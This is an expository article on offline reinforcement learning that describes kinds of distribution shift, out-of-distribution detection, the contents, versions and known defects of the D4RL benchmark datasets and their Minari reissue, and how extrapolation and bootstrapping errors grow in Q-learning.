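# D4RL and the detection of distribution shift in offline reinforcement learning

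## Learning from a fixed dataset and the kinds of distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose a sequence of actions that earns as much reward as possible. Usually it learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset of past experience produced by another controller or a person. This suits problems where experimenting is expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example, since hospitals already have records of what physicians did, and letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unacceptable.

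To do better than the recorded behavior, the program has to act differently at some point, and it may then encounter situations that the data cover thinly or not at all. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a program learned from and the data it encounters later. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides datasets and matching simulators, mostly for robots and vehicles, that researchers now routinely use to compare offline methods. Because each task has both a fixed dataset and a simulator in which to run the finished policy, D4RL is also convenient for studying how far a policy drifts from its data and whether a detector can flag the drift.

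### A robot and its record

A wheeled robot must drive from a loading bay to a charging dock, passing through a junction where it can turn left, turn right or go straight on. At every step, the robot is in a state s (its position, heading and speed). It takes an action a (a steering angle and a motor power), receives a reward r (1 on reaching the dock, 0 otherwise) and ends up in a next state s′. Together, (s, a, r, s′) form one transition, and a whole run of transitions is a trajectory.

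The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, a distribution ρ₀ over starting states, a rule p(s′ | s, a) for how the world responds to an action, a rule for the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The response rule is known as the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of a trajectory is

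r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so with γ = 0.99, reaching the dock after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 at the start. The aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Accurate Q-values would make the junction easy, because the robot could simply take the direction with the largest one.

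In the offline setting, the robot learns only from a dataset of transitions. The behaviour policy, written π_β, is whatever produced those transitions. It may be a hand-written controller, a person with a joystick or a mixture of several policies, and its action probabilities are often unknown.

A policy's occupancy describes how often it visits each state. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the common discounted form, which gives early visits more weight:

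ρ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one, though some papers leave it out. Multiplying ρ(s) by π(a | s) gives the occupancy of a state-action pair. When states and actions are continuous, any exact value has probability zero under a smooth distribution, so density, the probability per unit of space, is used instead. The support of a distribution is the set of states or state-action pairs with non-zero probability, or non-zero density in the continuous case.

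### Rare, absent, and where to draw the line

Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 passages through the junction. The robot turned left 990 times, turned right 10 times and never went straight on. Six of the 10 right turns led to the dock, so the estimated chance of success for a right turn is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.15. This estimate is imprecise, but more data from the same behaviour policy would make it more precise. The dataset contains no outcomes for going straight on. A neural network trained on it will still return a Q-value for that action by generalising from the turns, and the error in that value is extrapolation error.

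A dataset may contain no examples of going straight on for either of two reasons, and it looks the same in both cases. The behaviour policy may never go straight on, in which case a dataset a thousand times larger would contain none either. Or the policy may go straight on once in a thousand passages. The action is then inside the support, but a dataset of 1,000 passages still has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, probability of containing no examples of it.

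The difference between rare and absent cases matters because the rare ones may be important. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical data in which most patients receive adequate support and remain stable, while few are undertreated. A detector that treats rare cases as absent would mark the undertreated patients as out of distribution. Many methods accept this risk. For example, *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups actions of zero probability with actions of very small probability, since a dataset will rarely contain either.

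When a policy has only three directions to choose from, we can count how often each one appears in the data. But a real steering command is a continuous value such as 12.37 degrees, and even a million recorded steps will almost certainly not include the exact command a new policy proposes in the exact state where it proposes it. A detector therefore needs a rule for how close a state and action must be to recorded ones to count as covered by the data.

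The strictest definition of support does not help much with that decision. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) states the rule that the learned policy must give zero probability wherever the behaviour policy does. If the behaviour policy is a normal distribution around a preferred steering angle, its density is never zero, so the rule forbids nothing. Mao and colleagues instead count an action as supported when the behaviour policy's density π_β(a | s) exceeds a threshold ε. They compare this with two other rules. One allows only actions in the dataset, and the other allows any action within a fixed distance of one in the dataset.

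These rules can give different results even on a tiny dataset. Suppose the dataset contains four steering angles for some state: 0, 1, 2 and 20 degrees. If a new policy proposes 1.5 degrees, the dataset-only rule rejects it, but a distance rule with a radius of one degree accepts it. If the policy proposes 20 degrees, both rules accept it, but a density threshold may well reject it because a single isolated record adds little density.

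The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) therefore covers both states and actions outside the support and those in regions where the data are very sparse, and each method sets its own limit. A detector typically computes an OOD score that is higher for less familiar inputs, and flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold. *RAMAC* (2025) uses two detectors, each with a hand-set limit. The first flags an action if its distance to the nearest recorded action in similar states is more than three times the median such distance within the dataset. The second measures how far a state-action pair lies from the centre of the data, scaled by the data's spread, and flags pairs beyond the 95th percentile of that distance in the dataset, so by construction it labels about 5% of the training data OOD.

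*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect model of the density would not remove the arbitrariness. There are infinitely many ways to divide a continuous distribution into a "normal" 95% and an "abnormal" 5%. A density threshold selects the region of highest density, but that region depends on how the data are described. Suppose the robot's recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 metre per second. Measured over speed, slow and fast driving are equally dense. Measured over seconds per metre, which carries the same information, driving at 1 metre per second is a hundred times denser than driving at 0.1, and a density threshold would flag the slowest driving first. This result does not make density scores useless, but every such score assumes that a particular description of the robot is the right one.

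### Four factors that can change

"The data have shifted" can mean several different things, and a detector built for one of them may be blind to another. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates them by splitting the probability of a transition into four factors:

p(s, a, r, s′) = p(r | s, a, s′) · p(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) · ρ(s)

From right to left, these are where the robot is, what it does there, where it ends up and what it earns.

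A reward shift changes p(r | s, a, s′). For example, the building's owner might start deducting a point for driving across a busy walkway. A robot that keeps its old policy still visits the same places but gets less reward.

A dynamics shift changes p(s′ | s, a). For example, after someone waxes the floor, the same steering command turns the robot less sharply. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such changes, scales the friction or gravity of simulated robots by factors from 0.1 to 5, restricts the range of their joints and resizes their limbs. Under this shift, the state and action can both be familiar while the outcome is new. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022) point out in *DARA* that keeping a policy inside the recorded state-action pairs therefore gives no protection, because the same pair no longer leads to the same next state.

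Liu and colleagues also note that the dynamics in a finite dataset can differ from those of the environment that produced it. If the wheels slip on one turn in ten, a record of ten turns has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of containing no slip, and a model fitted to such a record predicts that the wheels never slip. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming deterministic dynamics. Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the properties that D4RL leaves largely unexplored.

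A policy shift changes π(a | s). For example, the behaviour policy might have turned left at a junction 99% of the time, while the trained policy always turns right. Offline learning can hardly avoid this shift, since the trained policy must differ from the behaviour policy to improve on it.

The last factor, ρ(s), mostly follows from the others. For the discounted occupancy defined above, it satisfies

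ρ(s′) = (1 − γ) · ρ₀(s′) + γ · Σₛ ρ(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

The starting states, the policy and the dynamics all appear in this equation, so a change in any of them can move the robot into different states. The reward does not appear, so a reward shift alone does not change which states the robot visits until someone retrains the policy. The change in visited states can be large. For example, only 1% of the recorded passages went into the right-hand corridor, but a policy that always turns right spends the whole second part of every trip there. Occasionally two changes cancel, as when a worn wheel pulls the robot left and a new policy steers further right.

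D4RL's standard evaluation contains policy shift and the state shift that comes with it. Researchers train a policy on a dataset, usually of about a million steps, and then run it in the same task's simulator, with the same dynamics and reward rule. In some of the maze datasets, the controller that collected the data was heading for different goals from the one the benchmark scores, but this affects the behaviour policy, not the reward rule. Lyu and colleagues mark D4RL as having no dynamics shift within a task, so researchers who need one have to add it. Liu and colleagues built variants of D4RL's walking and running robots with altered mass and joints, and *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines D4RL data with 5,000 transitions per task from modified robots. Good results under D4RL's ordinary protocol therefore show that a detector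 can recognise unfamiliar behaviour, but the protocol doesn't test whether it can detect changed dynamics, such as a slipperier floor.

### When a detector can act

Before training, one can inspect only the dataset, measuring its coverage and looking for regions with little data. Which of these gaps will matter depends on the policy, which doesn't exist yet. For example, sparse data from a right-hand corridor is harmless if the trained policy turns left. In 2020, Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

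During training, a detector can score the actions that the policy proposes. Many algorithms learn Q-values by moving Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ comes from the dataset and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. Levine and colleagues explain that such an algorithm evaluates Q-values only at recorded states, so unfamiliar actions can corrupt its training, but unfamiliar states cause problems only once the policy runs. Methods that learn a dynamics model and train on its predicted transitions can also encounter unfamiliar states during training, since a predicted state may lie far from the data. Tumay and colleagues therefore score each predicted next state together with the action, and reduce the reward when the log-density falls below a threshold chosen on validation data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) sets one threshold for actions and another for states.

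While the policy runs, a detector can compare predicted outcomes with observed ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) fits detectors to trajectories from normal operation and then scores each step of a new run. A change in dynamics or rewards normally can't be detected before this stage because detection requires new outcomes, although a small sample collected beforehand in the changed environment, like the 5,000 transitions above, would also work. An alarm at this stage comes too late to improve the training, but the robot can still stop or hand over to a safer controller.

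Unlike a fixed set of images, a running policy helps determine the detector's next inputs through its actions, which makes monitoring harder. If a wheel sticks and the robot drifts, the policy steers to correct the drift, and the following states reflect both the fault and the correction. Mittag and colleagues introduce action and dynamics faults while the policy is running because editing a finished recording would leave out the policy's response.

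## What the D4RL datasets contain

Before D4RL, researchers mostly tested offline methods on data from a reinforcement learning agent at some stage of training. Fu and colleagues wanted data closer to what real organisations record, so they added data from human demonstrations, hand-written controllers and mixtures of policies. Their 2020 list has 42 tasks in seven domains. Several tasks share a simulator and differ only in the data.

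| Domain | Task | Source of the data | Datasets and their transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Push a ball to a goal in a flat maze | Route planner with a hand-written controller | umaze 1,000,000; medium 2,000,000; large 4,000,000 |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to a goal in the same mazes | Route planner with a trained walking policy | umaze, umaze-diverse, medium-play, medium-diverse, large-play, large-diverse: 1,000,000 each |
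| Gym-MuJoCo | Make a simulated hopper, walker or half-cheetah run forward | Agents at different stages of training | random and medium 1,000,000 each; medium-expert 2,000,000; medium-replay 200,920 (hopper), 101,000 (half-cheetah), 100,930 (walker) |
| Adroit | Twirl a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball with a robot hand | People, an imitation of them, and a trained expert | human 5,000 (pen), 6,729 (door), 11,310 (hammer), 9,942 (ball); cloned and expert 500,000 each for the pen, 1,000,000 each for the others |
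| FrankaKitchen | Complete several kitchen jobs with a robot arm | People | complete 3,680; partial 136,950; mixed 136,950 |
| Flow | Drive automated cars so that traffic flows well on a ring road or at a merge | A model of human drivers, or random accelerations | controller and random, for each road: 1,000,000 each |
| CARLA | Drive a car from camera images | Hand-written driving controllers | lane 100,000; town 2,000,000, with a reduced version of 100,000 |

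Each dataset is a set of parallel arrays holding the observations, actions and rewards, plus two arrays that mark where an episode (one run of the task) ends. According to the README that the Farama Foundation maintains for the D4RL code, one array marks endings with a cause in the task, such as a fall, and the other marks episodes that ran out of time. A learning algorithm needs this distinction because a robot can earn no more reward after a fall, while one stopped by the time limit was still running. Treating the time limit as a fall would make the robot's Q-value too low.

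### What makes the data difficult

Fu and colleagues chose the tasks to cover properties of real data they expected to cause trouble. One is a narrow distribution, where the data occupy a small part of the state-action space. Expert demonstrations are often narrow because they contain few mistakes to learn from. In an article about the benchmark, they give the example of doctors who treat only very sick patients, few of whom live, and send mildly sick patients home, where nearly all recover. A naive algorithm could conclude that treatment kills, and there are no records of untreated, very sick patients to correct that error.

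Other datasets are undirected, meaning that the recorded behavior was not aimed at the task the benchmark scores. An algorithm can still learn the task from them by stitching together parts of different trajectories. Suppose one trajectory runs from A to B, another runs from B to C, and the task is to get from A to C. Copying a single trajectory would not complete the task, but Q-learning can find the full route. If each trajectory takes 50 steps, reaching C earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99, the first action out of B has a value of 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61. Repeated updates carry that value back along the first trajectory to A, where it becomes 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37.

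This only works if the two trajectories meet, or pass close enough for the neural network to treat the two states around B as alike. If they do meet, every transition on the new route is in the dataset even though the route itself is not. A detector that scores one transition at a time should then correctly leave the route unflagged, but one that scores whole trajectories might flag it by mistake.

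Sparse rewards make it hard to work out which of several hundred actions earned a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent must also find the reward by exploring, and the two difficulties are hard to separate. Fu and colleagues point out that a fixed dataset removes the need to explore and leaves only the problem of assigning credit. Suboptimal data, which contain no expert demonstrations, pose a different problem because imitating them can only reproduce mediocre behaviour.

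The last group of properties concerns the behaviour policy. A controller may have a memory, which makes it non-Markovian, or it may follow rules that the learner's type of policy can't represent. Suppose a maze controller passes through the same junction at the same speed twice, but pushes the ball north the first time and east the second because it is heading for different waypoints. Nothing in the recorded state explains the difference. If a researcher models π_β(a | s) as a single normal distribution, its centre will lie to the north-east, so the model will rate an action the controller never chose as the most typical one. Fu and colleagues warn about the same problem for importance weighting, which corrects recorded outcomes by the ratio between the new policy's action probabilities and the old policy's. Partial observability has a similar effect, since a human driver may react to something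 that the camera image doesn't show.

### Maze2D and AntMaze

In Maze2D, the state has four numbers (the ball's position and velocity) and the action has two. To collect the data, a program picks a random goal and plans waypoints to it, and a simple feedback controller pushes the ball from one waypoint to the next. When the ball reaches the goal, the program picks another, so the record is one long trajectory through the maze. The benchmark scores only one fixed goal, so the Farama Foundation's *Dataset Reproducibility Guide* lists a second script that relabels the rewards after collection.

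AntMaze replaces the ball with the Ant, a robot with eight joints whose state consists of 29 numbers. The same planner supplies the waypoints, and a trained policy walks the robot towards them. The reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the plain umaze dataset, the robot always heads from one fixed start towards one fixed goal. In the "diverse" datasets, both the start and the goal are random. In the "play" datasets, the robot travels between hand-picked places, which need not include the goal used in evaluation.

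Plain umaze probably covers mainly a single route, play the routes between the chosen places, and diverse the most ground. Fu and colleagues plotted the trajectories and found that the robot passed through every corridor of the large maze several times. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) nevertheless describes AntMaze's coverage as narrow and attributes this to the planner. Both descriptions can be correct, because the positions are spread across the whole maze, but at each position the data mainly show the robot walking in one style along a planned route. The data may include very little about what happens when the robot turns back halfway along a corridor or walks into a wall.

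Successful trajectories can also be rare. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) reports that 52% of the trajectories in umaze earned the reward, compared with 20% in medium-play, 12.5% in medium-diverse and 1.2% in umaze-diverse. That last dataset has 1,011 trajectories, so only about a dozen succeeded, even though a million transitions can cover a small maze quite well.

### The running robots

The Gym-MuJoCo datasets use three simulated robots that are standard in reinforcement learning research. MuJoCo is the physics simulator, and Gym is the software interface that programs use to control the robots. The hopper is a single leg with a state of 11 numbers and an action of three. The walker and the half-cheetah each have a state of 17 numbers and an action of six. All three robots earn reward for moving forward quickly. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, but ends early if the hopper or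 walker falls.

The agents that generated these datasets learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. The datasets are built in five ways.

- **Random.** Run a policy whose neural network has random initial settings and record a million steps. This gives varied actions but few useful states, because a hopper that moves at random soon falls over.
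- **Medium.** Train an agent with SAC, stop early, and record a million steps of the resulting policy. The data should cluster around one mediocre gait, with some variation from the policy's own randomness.
- **Medium-replay.** Train an agent up to the medium level and keep everything it experienced on the way. Online algorithms already store this in a memory called a replay buffer. It comes from many successive policies, from beginner to medium, so it should cover a wider range of behaviour than data from any one of them.
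- **Expert.** Train the agent to completion and record a million steps. Coverage should be narrow, with few falls or recoveries.
- **Medium-expert.** Join equal amounts of medium and expert data. This should give two clusters, one for each gait, and perhaps not much in between.

Figures for the hopper mostly match these expectations. In the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, *d4rl mujoco hopper* lists 1,029 episodes for the expert and 3,064 for the medium policy in the first version of the data. Each dataset has about a million steps, so the expert stayed up for about 970 steps on average and the medium policy for about 326. A detector trained on the expert data therefore has very few examples of falling to learn from.

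A dataset with wide coverage can still have low returns. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) compares the medium, medium-replay and expert datasets and describes medium-replay as the most diverse, with the lowest average return. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) uses hopper-medium-replay for its diagnostic experiments because that dataset's broader coverage gives a wider range of distances between the learner and the data.

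The word "medium" is only a rough guide to quality. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it at about a third of the expert's performance. But on the benchmark's own scale, where the expert scores 100, *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) gives averages of 41 for the half-cheetah, 44 for the hopper and 62 for the walker in the current data. Episodes within a dataset also vary widely. The best episode in hopper-medium earned 3,222, almost as much as the expert's average of 3,234, while the worst earned 316. The medium dataset therefore contains some near-expert behaviour, and a policy may be able to improve on the dataset's average without departing from the behaviour in it.

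### The hand, the kitchen and the roads

Adroit uses a simulated robot hand with 24 joints. Its human datasets contain 25 demonstrations per task, which people recorded by motion capture, according to Fu and colleagues. These datasets have the narrowest coverage in D4RL relative to the size of the problem, since the pen task's 5,000 transitions must represent a space with 45 state and 24 action dimensions. The expert data come from a policy that first learned from the demonstrations and then improved through online reinforcement learning.

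For the cloned datasets, Fu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the human demonstrations, ran it, and mixed the resulting data with the demonstrations in equal parts. The imitator's errors should add some new states around the human trajectories. However, the pen-cloned dataset has 500,000 transitions and only 5,000 human ones exist, so an equal mix would need about 50 copies of each human transition. The Farama Foundation's guide does not confirm whether the dataset contains these copies, because it still marks the script for the cloned data as "TODO". If the copies are there, they give the human data more weight without covering any new states. A detector that sets its limit by the typical distance between neighbouring records would then set it much too tight, because half the records would have an exact copy at distance zero.

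In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm has to move several objects into a desired arrangement, such as the microwave and a sliding cabinet open, the kettle on the top burner and the light on. The complete dataset contains people doing all the required jobs in order, and its 3,680 transitions should cover little beyond that sequence. In the partial and mixed datasets, people do various jobs that may be unrelated to the goal. Partial includes some trajectories that solve the whole task, which a method could succeed by picking out and copying. Mixed has no such trajectories, and Fu and colleagues consider it the hardest of the three because a policy has to combine pieces of different trajectories and cope with states between them that nobody visited.

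The "human" data in Flow come from the intelligent driver model, a hand-designed formula for how people follow the car ahead. This model should produce almost entirely orderly traffic. Fu and colleagues added the data from random accelerations to provide a wider distribution for comparison.

CARLA is a detailed driving simulator. Policies receive only a 48-by-48-pixel colour image from the driver's position, or 6,912 numbers per step. In the lane task, the recorded car follows a figure of eight using simple rules for staying in its lane and avoiding other cars. In the town task, it also turns randomly at junctions, and Fu and colleagues checked that it drove along each lane several times. The lane data should therefore be narrow and the town data much broader, at least in the locations they cover.

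### The normalised score

Returns on different tasks have very different sizes, so D4RL converts them to a common scale:

normalised score = 100 · (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

Here R is the average total reward per episode, without discounting. R_random is the average return from choosing actions uniformly at random, and R_expert is the return of a reference expert. For the hopper, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these as −20.27 and 3234.3. In 2020, a policy trained to imitate hopper-medium earned 923.5, which gives

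100 · (923.5 + 20.27) / (3234.3 + 20.27) = 29.0

The meaning of a score of 100 depends on the domain, so averaging scores across domains mixes different quantities. For the running robots, 100 is the return of an agent trained with SAC. For Adroit, it is the return of a policy that learned from human demonstrations and then improved online. For AntMaze, FrankaKitchen and CARLA, it is Fu and colleagues' estimate of the highest possible score. An AntMaze score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. For Maze2D and Flow, 100 is the performance of the hand-written controller that collected the data. A learned policy can beat that controller, and one method scored 196 on a Flow task in the original tests.

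All the datasets for one running robot share the same two reference returns, while each Maze2D maze has its own, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (2021) notes. Sharing the references makes it easy to compare policies trained on different hopper datasets, but the score doesn't show how far a policy has improved on its data. In the current version, a score of 45 is barely above the average episode score of 44 in hopper-medium, but three times the average of 15 in hopper-medium-replay. At that score, the policy trained on hopper-medium-replay probably behaves less like its average data than the one trained on hopper-medium, although it may just be copying the best episodes.

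### Separate tasks for tuning and evaluation

Offline algorithms have hyperparameters, such as how strongly to penalise unfamiliar actions, that can greatly change the results. Earlier researchers often chose these by running candidate policies in the simulator and keeping the best. Truly offline learning does not allow this, so scores obtained this way are too optimistic.

Fu and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers tune their settings on some tasks and evaluate on others without further tuning. The half-cheetah and the walker are for tuning, while the hopper and the Ant, here running in the open, are for evaluation. In Adroit, the pen and door tasks are for tuning, and the hammer and ball tasks are for evaluation. The maze domains have separate evaluation versions with the same layouts. The paper describes a split in every domain, but the published list leaves out FrankaKitchen,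 Flow and CARLA.

The same rule would make sense for a detector's threshold. Trying several thresholds in the hopper simulator and keeping the one with the best score uses information that an offline method is supposed to do without. So does using simulator scores to choose when to stop training. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) reports the score of the best saved policy from each training run, and warns that such scores are optimistic and not comparable with scores from the end of training.

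### Versions and defects

D4RL labels its datasets v0, v1 or v2, and the labels mean different things in different domains. For the running robots, a new version contains new data. According to the README, v2 fixed the hopper's performance and the recorded joint positions and velocities. The datasets' sizes also changed greatly between versions. The v2 figures below are from *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026), except the episode count, which is from *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*.

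| Dataset | v0 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium, episodes | 3,064 | 2,186 |
| hopper-medium-replay, transitions | 200,920 | 402,000 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay, transitions | 101,000 | 202,000 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, transitions | 100,930 | 302,000 |
| hopper-medium-expert, transitions | about 1,200,000 | 1,999,400 |

TensorFlow lists 6,328 episodes for hopper-medium-v1. Both v0 and v2 have about a million transitions, but v2 has fewer episodes, so the recorded hopper stayed up longer in v2, for about 457 steps per episode instead of 326.

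The last row of the table points to a probable mistake in v0. Fu and colleagues give the size of hopper-medium-expert as two million, but *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counted 1,199,953 transitions in the file. It also counted 200,918 in medium-replay and 999,034 in expert, which add up to 1,199,952. Someone seems to have combined the expert data with the medium-replay data instead of the medium data. If so, about 83% of the file is expert behaviour instead of half. This might also explain why, in the original tests, the hopper was the only robot for which adding expert data clearly helped.

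The reference returns stayed the same while the data changed, so a method can score higher on v2 than on v0 without being any better. This has caused confusion in published comparisons. Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence, was tested on v2, but its paper compared it with published v0 results for conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out the mismatch. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) found that most papers at the time used v0, often without making this clear, and that copying results from earlier papers spread the problem. Detection results are also hard to compare across versions, because a state that is far from all 200,920 transitions in the old replay data may have close neighbours among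 the 402,000 in the new.

Results on the same dataset version may still not be comparable, because the simulator can also affect scores. The developers of robomimic, a robot-learning library, ran several methods on v2 and matched most of the published results, but not a few for the half-cheetah. They suspect that a newer release of the software connecting Python to MuJoCo caused the differences.

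For AntMaze, FrankaKitchen and Adroit, *Value Memory Graph* (2022) reports that the versions contain exactly the same transitions and that the later ones correct errors in the accompanying information, such as where episodes end. The pen demonstrations fit this account. People recorded 25 demonstrations, and TensorFlow lists 50 episodes in v0 and 25 in v1, so v0 seems to have cut each demonstration in half. A false ending can badly distort Q-values if the data mark it as a true end of the task, because the algorithm then learns that no reward lies beyond that point.

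*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) describes another AntMaze problem, a bug that makes the evaluation simulator use one fixed goal in every episode, although the data are based on a new random goal each time. The best policy for a random, hidden goal is to sweep quickly through all the likely places, while the best policy for a fixed goal is to walk straight to it. The paper fixes the bug by making the simulator choose random goals as well, and it leaves AntMaze out of its main results because the scores changed so much. Unlike the deliberate mismatch of goals in the play datasets, the bug also changes what the recorded rewards mean.

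Papers still use different versions of the datasets. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) reports results on v2 of AntMaze and v1 of Adroit, while *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* uses v2 of AntMaze but v0 of Adroit. Some fixes have not been merged into the official code. The Farama Foundation's *Pull requests* page lists an open fix for a bug that makes the software ignore the random seed, and another for CARLA images whose shape does not match the simulator's.

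### The Minari reissue

The original D4RL depends on versions of Gym and the MuJoCo bindings that are no longer maintained. The Farama Foundation has moved development to Minari, a library for storing and sharing reinforcement learning data. Each Minari dataset can include a description of its simulator, the random seeds and the software versions needed to reproduce it. Younis and colleagues describe a D4RL collection of 31 datasets: eight for Point Maze (the successor to Maze2D), six for AntMaze, 12 for Adroit, three for the kitchen and two for a small grid world. The collection omits CARLA and Flow, which, according to the README, "was never really used".

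How closely a Minari dataset matches the D4RL original depends on the domain. The Farama Foundation's *minari dataset generation scripts* convert the Adroit data directly from D4RL's v1 files, but they generate new maze data with new simulators and a newly trained walking policy. In the kitchen domain, it is unclear which dataset is "mixed" and which is "partial". Younis and colleagues write that mixed contains trajectories that complete all four tasks and partial does not, which is the reverse of the original description. Checking the trajectories before using either dataset to test stitching would show which description is correct.

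The new AntMaze data seem considerably easier. The recorded robot in the data Younis and colleagues describe reaches its goal more than 80% of the time, far above the rates in the original datasets. Imitation scores 97.7 on the new umaze data, while *ReBRAC-v2* lists a score of 55 for imitation on the original umaze data. Part of the gap may come from reporting the best saved policy, but Younis and colleagues also warn against comparing AntMaze results with older ones. The datasets are easy to confuse because both collections have a "v2" of umaze. The rules can also differ. In the Farama Foundation's *umaze v1*, an earlier Minari release, an episode continues after the robot reaches the goal, so the robot keeps collecting reward for staying there.

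Point Maze scores are not comparable with Maze2D scores either, because the new task gives the policy the goal's location and uses different reference returns. For the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, Minari has a separate collection that is not meant to reproduce D4RL. Its datasets come in three levels, simple, medium and expert, with no counterpart to medium-replay. The experts are also stronger, with 1.34 times the return of D4RL's reference expert on the half-cheetah and 1.49 times on the walker, so a score of 100 represents a faster robot. Minari's medium half-cheetah data is also better than D4RL's. Imitating it scores 95 on this stricter scale, while the average episode in D4RL's halfcheetah-medium scores 41 on the old one.

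## How a learned policy leaves its data and why the errors grow

Most offline methods tested on D4RL learn Q-values through the Bellman update, which moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′). The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but a′ comes from the policy being trained, and Q(s′, a′) is the neural network's current estimate. The update corrects the network only at recorded state-action pairs, so if the behaviour policy never took a′ in s′, the target includes an estimate that no real outcome has been used to correct.

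The recorded robot passed the junction 1,000 times without ever going straight on. Suppose that going straight on leads to a locked door, so its true value is 0. The network has no data on that action and returns 0.9 for it, compared with 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right. A policy that picks the largest value therefore goes straight on. For the recorded step that brought the robot to the junction, the reward is 0 and the target is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, whereas a right turn would have given a target of 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The Q-value for approaching the junction is now about 0.3 too high, even though the dataset contains 1,000 examples of that step. Further updates carry the error back to the loading bay.

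If the network had instead returned 0.2 for going straight on, that estimate would also have been wrong, but the policy would have turned right and the error would not have spread. An error in the estimate for an unrecorded action spreads only when it makes that action look like the best one.

### How a small bias accumulates

Choosing the largest of several noisy estimates gives a result that is too high on average, even if each estimate is correct on average. Suppose three actions are all worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the others. The largest estimate is 0.6 unless all three are too low, which has a probability of 1/8. Its average is therefore

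7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.575

which is 0.075 too high. The bias grows with the number of actions. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias is about 0.08 for three actions, 0.15 for ten and 0.25 for a hundred. In an offline dataset the errors are also unequal, since they tend to be largest for actions with few or no records, and the maximum often falls on one of those.

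A robot with continuous actions cannot compare all of them, so actor-critic algorithms train a second network, the actor, to output actions with high Q-values. This leads to the same problem. Levine and colleagues point out that if the actor can produce an unfamiliar action whose Q-value is mistakenly large, it will learn to do so.

Now suppose the maximisation adds the same bias e in every round of updates. After the first round, the targets are too high by γe. The second round starts from these inflated values and adds e again, which gives γ(e + γe) = γe + γ²e. The error keeps growing towards

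γe + γ²e + γ³e + … = γe / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the error is 99e. A bias of 0.075 therefore becomes an error of about 7.4, in a task where the robot can earn at most 1. About half of that error builds up in the first 69 rounds.

The error settles if the bias is constant, but it may keep growing if the bias grows with the Q-values. Suppose a running robot returns to similar states at every stride, and the network always rates some unrecorded action 5% above its true value. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round then multiplies the Q-value by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, so the value doubles about every 18 rounds without limit.

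Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe this accumulation with an inequality. If ζₖ is the total error after k rounds and δₖ is the new error made in round k, then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

Each update discounts the error at the next state and adds it to the new error, δₖ. Kumar and colleagues expect δₖ to be high for out-of-distribution actions because training never directly reduces it there. They call the resulting error "bootstrapping error" because bootstrapping means updating one estimate from another.

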